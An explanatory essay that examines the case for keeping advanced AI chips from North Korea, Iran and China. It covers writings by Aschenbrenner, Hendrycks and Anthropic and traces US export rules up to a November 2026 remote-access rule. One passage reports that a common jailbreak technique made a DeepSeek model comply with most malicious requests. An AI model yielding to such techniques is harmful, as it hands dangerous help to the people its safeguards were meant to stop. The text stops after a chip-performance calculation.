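# Rogue states, advanced AI and the case for restricting computing power

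## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Some strategists and AI developers want governments to keep hostile regimes, especially North Korea and Iran, from getting advanced AI chips. They reason that such a regime could use advanced AI to build weapons of mass destruction, or to extort other countries by threatening to use them. They also reason that the regime cannot run advanced AI without the chips. Their argument is based partly on an older American debate about "rogue states", a political label with no legal definition for governments that the speaker accuses of defying international rules and seeking weapons of mass destruction. It is also based on nuclear nonproliferation, the practice of keeping nuclear weapons from spreading by controlling the materials, equipment or knowledge needed to make them.

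Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the claim in its shortest form in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness: "Rogue states could use it to threaten annihilation." "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which did not exist when he wrote. His example is North Korea, which the US government believes has an offensive biological weapons programme but only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. Aschenbrenner asks what happens once millions of superintelligent AI systems remove that limit.

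### Five premises

Getting from that sentence to an embargo on chips takes five premises:

- AI would give a hostile regime a mass-casualty capability that it lacks today, that is, the means to kill thousands of people or more in one attack or campaign.
- The regime would use that capability, either to kill or to extract concessions.
- Neither the threat of retaliation nor defences such as vaccines and better-secured computer systems would contain it.
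- The capability requires a large amount of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models.
- Other countries can withhold that compute at a cost they find acceptable.

The premises about capability, intent and containment describe a danger, while the two about compute support restricting chips as the remedy. Someone can therefore believe in the danger and still think an embargo pointless, for instance because a small, cheap model would be enough to cause it. A reader who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about a 33% chance. This doesn't refute the argument, because governments insure against disasters far less likely than that. The cheaper the restriction, the lower the probability needed to justify it, and a cheap one could be worth having at well below 33%.

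The words "that it lacks today" matter because a rogue state may already have dangerous capabilities. North Korea, for example, has nuclear weapons. The relevant measure for such a regime is uplift, meaning how much more it could do with an AI system than with the scientists, laboratories and arsenals it has now. Showing that an AI model knows a great deal about pathogens does not establish uplift for a government that already employs microbiologists.

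### Using a weapon and threatening with it

Aschenbrenner wrote "threaten", which is different from attacking. A regime that threatens harm is trying to coerce another state into acting or refraining from acting. Specialists call the threat compellence when it demands a change in behaviour ("hand over the territory or we release this") and deterrence when it forbids one ("if you invade, we release this").

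In *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the 2002 National Security Strategy, the George W. Bush administration accused rogue states of wanting weapons of mass destruction "to be used as threats or offensively", that is, for both coercion and killing. It mostly described blackmail meant to deter intervention, in which a regime attacks a neighbour and uses the threat of such weapons to stop the United States from coming to the neighbour's aid. This fear is narrower than the fear that a regime will demand tribute, and historically more familiar.

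Killing and coercion require different evidence. For an attack, the weapon has to work and the regime has to accept the consequences. For coercion, the target has to believe the threat, so the regime must reveal something of what it holds, and it must want to survive long enough to benefit from the concession. Coercion is therefore hard to reconcile with the premise that deterrence fails, because a ruler who bargains with a threat is weighing gains against losses and can in principle be deterred. The Bush administration wrote that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists, but it claimed only that the threat of retaliation, on its own, was "less likely to work" against leaders of rogue states because they take more risks.

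### Compute, model weights and chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out why a government might try to regulate AI through its hardware. The paper has nineteen authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. Skilled people build an AI model from data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. In training, the developer feeds vast amounts of data through the model and adjusts the numbers inside it until it performs well. The amount of compute required depends on how many of those numbers the model has, how much data is used and how many times the data is repeated. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, can occupy thousands of specialised chips in one data centre.

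The numbers that training produces are called the model weights. Inference means running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Running one copy takes far less computing power than training did, but running many copies at once takes many chips.

A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others guard them, with uncertain success. Aschenbrenner fears that North Korea and Iran will steal the weights of a superintelligence. A chip embargo would not keep the weights from them, but it would limit how many copies of the model they could run. The case for an embargo is therefore much stronger against millions of AI scientists working on bioweapons, which would need an enormous number of chips,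 than against a handful of copies advising an existing weapons laboratory, which would need very few.

Sastry and colleagues point to four properties of hardware that explain why the argument targets chips, even though the model is the dangerous thing. Large AI installations are detectable, since they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, whereas someone can share a file or an algorithm and still have it. Chips are also quantifiable, so an official can count them and calculate what they can do. Finally, a small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits, so a government that wants to control the trade has few companies to watch.

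The most cited comparison is with uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, with licences, inspections and records of every transfer. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. To support the proposal, they report a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its performance on standard tests. The models they plot used roughly 10²² to 10²⁵ operations.

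That correlation is good evidence that more compute increases general ability, but weaker evidence for the argument's premise about particular dangerous abilities. A regime that wants help with one pathogen doesn't need a model that is good at law and mathematics. The limits that Sastry and colleagues list for their approach include smuggling, better algorithms and hardware, which lower the cost of any given ability, and narrow models that have dangerous capabilities but need little compute. Their approach would not cover those narrow models, because they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. They also decline to prescribe specific policies, and they disagree among themselves about which controls, if any, are desirable.

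### The label "rogue state"

*Rebels without a conscience* (Homolar, 2011) traces how American officials have changed what they mean by "rogue state". In the 1970s "pariah" or "outlaw" described governments that brutalised their own people, such as Pol Pot's in Cambodia and Idi Amin's in Uganda. In 1985 President Reagan shifted the emphasis to terrorism and named Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua as "outlaw governments". He left out Iraq, which the United States was then supporting in the Iran–Iraq War. Weapons of mass destruction became part of the definition around the end of the Cold War, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the North Korean nuclear crisis of 1993–94 helped officials combine repression, terrorism and weapons into a single idea.

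Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, turned the idea into a doctrine in *Confronting Backlash States* (Lake, 1994). He called on the United States to contain and eventually transform regimes that resisted the worldwide trend toward democracy and free markets. He meant five regimes: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric* (O'Sullivan, 2000) quotes his criterion, a "chronic inability to engage constructively with the outside world".

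The Clinton administration dropped the word "rogue" in June 2000 in favour of "states of concern". The Bush administration brought it back, and its 2002 strategy listed five attributes of rogue states. It said that they brutalise their people and squander national wealth, they break international law and threaten their neighbours, they are determined to acquire weapons of mass destruction, they sponsor terrorism, and they reject basic human values and hate the United States. Hatred is harder to verify than a weapons programme, which inspectors can look for.

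Some critics said Washington applied the label selectively. Robert Litwak, who had earlier worked on nonproliferation at the National Security Council, made this case in a book that the Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive, Claims Author of New Book* summarises. He argued that Cuba was neither developing weapons of mass destruction nor supporting terrorism, and was on the list because of the political influence of Cuban-Americans, while Syria and Pakistan had links to terrorism but stayed off because the United States needed their help elsewhere. Hoyt (2000), however, included Syria and Sudan among the states usually given the label. O'Sullivan objected to the term itself, concluding that it was pejorative rather than analytical and that it left policymakers with punishment as their only option because it implied the countries were past rehabilitation.

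The other complaint was that calling a regime a rogue prejudges whether it is rational. Homolar asks why the world's only superpower planned its forces around much weaker countries, which officials described as irrational and unpredictable. Her explanation is largely that a new enemy gave the defence establishment in Washington a reason to keep its Cold War forces. In April 1992 the Senate rejected an additional cut of less than 2 percent to the president's military spending plan, and Senator Bob Dole attributed the vote to the unexpected rise of enemies like Saddam Hussein. MERIP's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998) had already described the doctrine as a successful rationale for military budgets. Homolar grants that the regimes may pose a very real threat, but this history shows that a government's presence on a list of rogues is poor evidence about how its leaders make decisions.

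North Korea's record illustrates the problem. In 1994, the year of Lake's article, this supposedly unreachable regime negotiated and signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, which set out reciprocal steps meant to end its nuclear weapons programme. North Korea later built nuclear weapons anyway, which makes it a bad partner but hardly an irrational one.

The AI version of the argument has the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring great powers but denying chips to "rogue actors", because these are "less predictable" and because deterrence, in their view, requires that only rational actors hold destabilising AI. If "rogue" means "not deterrable", the premise that rogue actors cannot be deterred is true by definition. Showing that a particular government cannot be deterred requires evidence about that government.

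### Small pariah states, Russia and China

The phrase "hostile regimes" can cover many governments, and the five premises are much more likely to be true of some than of others. Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue actors as terrorist groups and small pariah states, but they take their main examples from terrorism, including Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. AI that gave a cult the skills of a state laboratory would be a disaster, but it would add little to what a state laboratory can already do. A state also has territory and a ruling elite that an enemy can strike in retaliation.

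The premise about denial is most plausible for small pariah states, because North Korea and Iran have no industry that could replace imported chips at scale. It is less certain how much AI would add to their capabilities and how many chips they would need.

Russia does not fit the pattern well. In 2002 the Bush administration presented it as a partner with which the United States had moved from confrontation to cooperation. It is now on the US list of countries under an arms embargo, along with North Korea, Iran and China, and that list also shapes the chip rules. Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal, so it has always been able to kill, and threaten to kill, on a mass scale. Because it already has this capability, an argument for denying it chips has to rest on something else, such as the risk that they would give it new ways to get past its opponents' defences.

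Aschenbrenner treats China differently, as a competitor for superintelligence, and worries more about conquest and permanent dictatorship than about extortion. In 2024 he thought China could probably make adequate AI chips domestically in large numbers within a few years and build power stations faster than the United States. He wants the United States to stay well ahead and then offer Beijing a deal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to restrain both Washington and Beijing. Neither plan depends on denying China powerful AI altogether, which is the aim of an embargo on North Korea. Chip controls could therefore work against North Korea even if they failed to stop China. The reasons for slowing a rival superpower also do not by themselves show that a small dictatorship with the same chips could hold the world to ransom.

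## The case for denying computing power to hostile regimes

People who want to keep advanced chips from hostile governments disagree about which governments matter most and about whether it is more important to guard the chips or the finished models.

### North Korea's shortage of scientists

Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that North Korea's biological weapons programme is limited by its reliance on a "small circle of top scientists". With a superintelligent model, the regime could run copies of the model instead of training or recruiting more experts, and he expects it to hold other countries hostage with the resulting weapons.

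This reasoning depends on a lack of expertise being the main obstacle. If North Korea mostly lacks equipment, materials or safe ways to test a pathogen, more scientists, human or artificial, would help less. The reasoning also depends on North Korea running millions of AI copies, and the essay does not explain where it would get the chips.

Aschenbrenner sees the example as part of a long trend of technology making destruction cheaper. He expects AI to compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. If some of the new weapons are cheap enough, small states and even terrorist groups could afford them.

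His main remedy is for the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence well before anyone else, ideally by about two years. With a lead of only two months, he argues, the United States would race ahead without checking that it could control its systems. If its laboratories also leaked, several rogue states might be close behind, each building its own arsenal. A two-year lead would give the United States time to slow down when necessary and then set terms for everyone else.

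His model is the nuclear bargain, in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted nonproliferation, and backed the arrangement with its military power. China and other adversaries would get a promise of noninterference and a share of AI's peaceful benefits. He doesn't trust a treaty signed before that point, because any signatory could cheat to gain a few months' lead, and that lead could be decisive. In his account, Cold War arms control was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and no secret programme could overturn the balance. His plan relies on hostile regimes weighing an offer and accepting it, so his version of the argument doesn't depend on their being irrational.

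But "most of all", he writes, the United States must lock down its AI laboratories before they lose their key discoveries or the model weights. In June 2024, he feared they would lose the discoveries within 12 to 24 months, a period that has since ended.

Aschenbrenner puts secrecy ahead of chip restrictions because he credits better algorithms with at least half of AI progress. He estimates that America's advantage in algorithms could soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, yet someone could explain the essential methods in a one-hour call. A thief who took the finished model's weights wouldn't even need those methods. Aschenbrenner calls the US export controls on chips "incredibly prescient" and wants companies to build their largest data centres in America rather than in dictatorships, but he sees both measures as ways to protect a lead that theft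 could erase.

### Sabotage for great powers, denial for pariahs

Hendrycks and colleagues think a race of this kind would end in sabotage. Rivals would fear a country close to building superintelligence because it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would deter any great power from openly bidding for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

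The sabotage could escalate. A government would start with espionage, then interfere covertly, such as by corrupting a rival's training data or making its chips fail more often. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues consider defence impractical. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to put data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only serves ordinary customers.

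This kind of deterrence works by influencing a government's intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues do not trust it to restrain terrorists and small pariah states, so they propose limiting those actors' capabilities instead. They also point out that an AI-assisted cyberattack may be hard to trace, and an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation. This argument is reasonable for sabotage or killing but weaker for extortion, because a state that wants territory or sanctions relief has to identify itself to its victim.

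The division between great powers and pariahs is also less clear than it looks, because sabotage can stop a project whether or not its owner is rational. Hendrycks and colleagues' own example of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and American officials have counted Iran among the outlaw states since 1985. A great power could attack a North Korean data centre in the same way. The better reasons for withholding chips beforehand are practical. A small project is harder to find than a huge one, and attacking a country with nuclear weapons is much more likely to start a war than refusing to sell it chips.

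### How the chip controls would work

Under the proposal, a company selling high-end AI chips would first apply for a licence from an agency such as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The application would identify the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Sellers with good records might not need a licence as long as they reported every resale or move. Officials would then have a register of where each chip should be.

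Inspectors would then check the register. Hendrycks and colleagues want more enforcement officers to visit data centres in person, tamper-evident cameras to confirm that the declared chips are still there, and satellites to look for undeclared data centres. They give the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and then ships them illegally to China. Offenders would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. Officials would also verify that owners had scrapped their obsolete chips rather than resold them.

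Manufacturers could add location checks by updating a chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs it. The chip would exchange signals with several landmarks at known positions, and the delay would show the maximum distance between the chip and each landmark. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a landmark gets a reply to its query within that time, the chip cannot be more than about 150 kilometres away.

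Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which they consider precise enough to tell whether it is in the right country. That would be enough to show that a chip sold to Texas was in Iran. But Pyongyang is less than 200 kilometres from Seoul, so a check with an error of hundreds of kilometres could confuse the two.

A chip that detected it was in a forbidden place could shut down. Manufacturers could also make chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new cryptographic permission, or that connect only to an approved list of other chips, which would make it harder for a smuggler to combine many chips into one large machine. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but they do not claim the measures would be perfect and treat them as a supplement to export controls.

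They also hope China would track its own chips, for the same reason the United States wants Russia to track its fissile material. China's cooperation would matter a great deal for an embargo on North Korea, because the two countries share a border and China makes its own AI chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues would protect model weights against well-funded terrorist groups and disloyal employees, but not against the most capable states. They argue that stopping those states could take years and would drive away the many Chinese nationals who do research at American AI companies. North Korea falls between these two levels of threat. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, a record that few terrorist groups could match. If North Korea stole a model's weights, a shortage of chips would be one of the few limits on what it could do with them.

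Some advocates of restricting computing power would also like an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, because nobody can take them back once they are published.

### Anthropic's case against selling to China

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching the best American models, at least in some respects, and at lower cost. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made US chip controls on China more important, not less. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he explained how this position fits with his older worry about an AI race. If the two countries are evenly matched, he said, each has reason to keep advancing the technology, and almost nothing will stop them. A clear American lead would leave more room for caution,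 an argument Aschenbrenner also makes.

In an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The US government was then moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) gives a longer version of the quotation, in which the seller also brags that Boeing made the casings.

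North Korea stands for China in Amodei's comparison, which was not about selling chips to Pyongyang. The comparison is inexact, because a nuclear weapon has one use, while an H200 can be used to translate documents or to find weaknesses in a power grid's software. China also has nuclear weapons already, so the sale would not give it its first means of mass killing.

At Davos Amodei also said that the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making chips, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). The head of Google DeepMind said there that China's technology was just months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Both can be right if Amodei meant chips and the head of DeepMind meant AI models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4 percent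 as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But it puts the best American models "at least several months" ahead.

Anthropic attributes the difference to smuggled chips, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. It wants the US government to close these routes and thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A sceptic could read the same figures as evidence that good models need fewer chips than Anthropic supposes. The Huawei figure is not enough to decide between these explanations, because it excludes the foreign chips that Chinese companies use.

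Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and critics accuse it of stoking fears to limit competition, according to the technology news site The Decoder. But the company has conflicting interests. eWeek pointed out that Nvidia, which wanted to make the sales, had announced a plan with Microsoft to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

Anthropic focuses mainly on dangers other than extortion. In *2028* it warns that the Chinese government could use AI to automate repression, strengthen its army and break into foreign computer systems. The paper doesn't mention North Korea or Iran. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) treats biological and cyber weapons mainly as a risk of misuse by small actors, and export controls as a remedy for large actors who might impose totalitarian rule. According to The Decoder, Amodei singles out four technologies as tools of oppression: swarms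 of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI that advises on strategy. A poor dictatorship with a weapons programme doesn't fit well into either group of actors.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a wider embargo. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to "adversaries", which would surely include North Korea and Iran. He expects AI to become a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which could produce biological agents or weapons systems, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains. A government with 100 million of these geniuses could assign 10 million to weapons research. Amodei writes that a nation only three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

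This comparison makes a small pariah state look weak. If a three-year lead is decisive, a regime that can neither build nor buy frontier AI will be among the swordsmen, and its threats should lose force over time. To hold stronger countries to ransom, it would need a weapon that works against an opponent with much better technology. An engineered disease might be such a weapon, since Amodei, like Hendrycks and colleagues, believes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. The case for denying chips to North Korea, unlike the case for denying them to China, depends on weapons of this sort.

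Controls on China could still affect smaller regimes through open-weight models. Anthropic warns that once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, any state or group can remove its safeguards and use it. Those safeguards may already be weak. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting round refusals, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Slowing Chinese laboratories would also slow the improvement of models that North Korea can download for free. But Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private, which weakens this reason for the controls.

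### Small probabilities and very large harms

None of these authors puts a number on the chance that a hostile regime will use AI for extortion or mass killing. They may not need one if the harm would be large enough. A restriction is worth its cost when

reduction in the probability of disaster × harm > cost of the restriction.

Suppose that chip controls cost $10 billion a year, that the disaster would kill a million people, and that a government is willing to spend $10 million to save one life. The harm would then be $10 trillion, so the controls are worth having if they lower the annual probability of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points.

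How much the controls reduce the probability of disaster matters more here than the probability itself. If the annual chance of disaster were 1 percent, controls that prevented one disaster in ten would just break even. Controls that the regime could easily evade would be worth nothing, however destructive the weapon.

Broader controls impose a greater burden. Chipmakers would lose very little by refusing to sell to North Korea, which has a small, poor economy. Tracking every advanced chip in the world to keep any from reaching North Korea through another country would burden every buyer.

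A critic could object that this reasoning would justify too much. If the potential harm were large enough, it would also support barring a hostile country's students from biology degrees, or bombing its laboratories. People have taken similar reasoning seriously before. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union and China both went on to build nuclear arsenals and neither has used them in war, though this doesn't show that the risk was small.

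Hendrycks and colleagues do not answer the objection directly, but they offer a test that limits the reasoning. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and the harm can grow to a catastrophic scale. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they consider restriction debatable.

Under this test, most technology would remain unrestricted. They think it rules out spreading the means to engineer diseases, because a pathogen can multiply faster than researchers can develop a cure. They think it also rules out spreading the means to attack power grids and water systems, because operators sometimes leave known software flaws unrepaired for years or decades.

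The test works best for a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen. It is harder to apply to chips because the same chip can serve a vaccine developer or a weapons laboratory. A model with an expert virologist's skills fails the test much more clearly than the hardware it runs on, so the test supports guarding dangerous models more strongly than a chip embargo.

Another answer to the critic is that the calculation has to include the harm a precaution might cause. A preventive war could kill as many people as the disaster it was meant to avert. An embargo does better by this standard, although a regime that feels cornered may work harder on its weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues also regard denial as a temporary measure, meant to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

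For now, Amodei would regulate AI models roughly as governments regulate aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block unsafe releases. He would treat them like "weaponizable nuclear materials" only once they threaten humanity as a whole. But he wants democracies to tighten controls on chip exports now.

He describes export controls as one of several policies that "preserve optionality", but there is good reason to treat them differently from the others. A government that refuses a sale today can approve it next year, but it cannot easily recover chips that have left the country. That loss is less permanent than a leak of model weights, because chips wear out and newer ones outperform them.

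Hendrycks and colleagues mention one numerical limit on acceptable risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the tolerable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues would like governments to keep the risk of losing control of AI near that level. They do not apply the figure to rogue states, and it would be of little use there because North Korea's existing nuclear weapons almost certainly pose a greater risk, with or without AI chips.

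### Chips or model weights

Aschenbrenner is the author most worried about extortion by rogue states, but his argument depends less on chip controls than the other authors' arguments do. In his scenario, North Korea steals the weights of a superintelligence. A secure laboratory would prevent the theft, and the regime would then have to train its own model, which would require thousands of imported chips. Export officials would only have to block a few very large purchases. If the laboratory failed to protect the weights, they would have to block small purchases too.

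Hendrycks and colleagues need both limits on chips and controls on who can obtain or use AI models. Since they have chosen not to defend weights against the most capable states, they rely on a shortage of chips to limit what a state could do with a stolen model. That shortage gives weak protection against the biological attacks they fear, because a small team may need only one copy of a model to guide it through making a pathogen. To stop that team, developers would have to keep the weights private and check who their customers are.

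Chip controls matter most to Anthropic's case against China. Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, and Anthropic believes they would match or surpass American models if they had enough chips. Better protection for American model weights would not prevent this, because the laboratories can train their own models. It would not prevent distillation either, which needs only a model's answers, though Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips would make distillation harder too.

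Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories working at the frontier. Governments that lack such laboratories, including North Korea's and Iran's, are more likely to steal a model, download one or rent access to one than to train their own. The developer who holds the weights then has the first chance to stop them, and a chip embargo matters only if they want to run the model on a large scale at home.

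## How the argument appears in US chip export rules

The United States already denies advanced AI chips to North Korea and Iran. Old embargoes cover nearly all American trade with both countries, and since October 2022 BIS has added specific controls on chips. The government designed the chip controls mainly to hold back China, but they can look like the rogue-state argument turned into law because officials have also named weapons of mass destruction among their reasons.

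### The rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rule stopped the American designers Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the policy a "genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations".

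When BIS announced the rule, it said China was using such technology to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to abuse human rights. Weapons of mass destruction were therefore part of the official case from the start, but the fear was that chips would improve an arsenal China already had rather than give it a mass-casualty capability for the first time.

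A year later BIS closed two gaps. Chinese companies could have combined a larger number of weaker chips, so BIS began to restrict chips by their performance for a given area as well as by their total performance. BIS had also seen Chinese organisations obtain restricted goods through third countries. The 2022 rule had applied primarily to China and Macau, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), so BIS widened the licence requirement. It now covered 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

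Iran and North Korea were among the 43 countries that came under the main chip licensing rule as part of an effort to stop leaks to China. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS would presume approval for most sales to places like Vietnam or Saudi Arabia. For China, Iran, North Korea and the other countries under a US arms embargo, it would presume denial, so applicants should expect a refusal.

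The October 2023 rule also required a seller anywhere in the world to get a licence before supplying restricted chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever that company operated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed this authority even over chips made outside the United States, because their makers use American technology. It made these changes in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which amended the previous year's controls. In a later notice, BIS said the two sets of rules restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". It did not mention extortion or small pariah states in that statement of purpose.

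### Who is in Country Group D:5

BIS calls the list of arms-embargoed countries Country Group D:5. The State Department decides which countries are under an arms embargo, and the chip rules use those decisions. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, names 24 countries, though other law firms count 22.

All five of Lake's backlash states are on Katten's list, and so are China and Russia. But the list also includes Haiti, the Central African Republic and Zimbabwe, which nobody in this debate describes as likely to hold the world to ransom. A country can be under an arms embargo because of a civil war or a repressive government, even if it has no weapons programme. Being on the D:5 list is therefore weak evidence that American officials think a country would use AI for mass killing.

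### The AI Diffusion Rule and the 2025 policy statement

The Biden administration came closer to the rogue-state argument when it published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, days before it left office. Officials warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. They also proposed requiring licences for advanced chips sent to any country, a much broader remedy than before.

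The terms would have depended on the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient accepted, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A customer outside the embargoed countries could have received small orders without a licence, up to a yearly total of 26,900,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip power. The White House put this at about 1,700 advanced chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

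The rule would also have controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, more than any of the models behind Hendrycks and colleagues' correlation between compute and performance. Exporting such weights would often have required a licence. Of the rules discussed here, only this one would have covered both chips and trained models.

BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced it would replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

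That same month BIS issued a policy statement that resembles the rogue-state argument more closely than any of the rules do. BIS warned that training AI models on advanced chips could support military intelligence work or weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries and Macau. A company might need a licence if it knew a model would serve those purposes. This could apply to a seller supplying a data centre in a third country, and to an American helping to train the model.

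The policy statement had limited force. It explained how older controls on weapons programmes could apply to AI, but did not create a general ban on training models for customers in those countries. It also depended on what the supplier knew, and a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to reveal its purpose. In separate guidance, BIS told exporters to look more carefully at data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts. That helps to find large commercial projects but could miss a weapons laboratory, which might need only a small data centre.

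### Easier sales to China in January 2026

On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The chips had to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800, met this limit, but its newer B200, at 36,000, did not. Amodei objected to this relaxation at Davos five days later.

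The relaxation came with conditions. According to the Federal Register, a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50 percent of what it had shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The exporter had to show that making chips for China would not take factory capacity away from chips for American buyers. The Chinese recipient had to screen its own customers to avoid giving forbidden parties remote access.

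The first two conditions protect American customers' supply of chips, a goal unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. The third could help keep North Korean users off machines in China, if the recipients carried out the checks.

North Korea and Iran gained nothing from the change. Katten reports that direct sales to D:5 countries still face a presumption of denial, except for weaker chips bound for China or Macau. American policy therefore treats China as a rival with which some trade may be worthwhile, but does not treat North Korea or Iran that way. This distinction fits the rogue-state argument, but also the simpler explanation that North Korea and Iran offered no legal market worth reopening.

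### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A company that could not buy restricted chips could still rent time on them in someone else's data centre. The National Law Review explains that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as BIS tightened sales to China, and that companies in those four countries built data centres that sold computing power to Chinese customers. Anthropic had asked Washington to close this route through foreign data centres.

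BIS had contributed to the gap. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, the agency had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider did not send the customer any hardware, software or technology.

A new interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts this practice. Such rules take effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" there means advanced AI in general, including today's systems, whereas Aschenbrenner meant far more capable AI.

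**The trigger.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, or will do so. To work out a chip's TPP, BIS takes the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, doubles it, and multiplies the result by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers:

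2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

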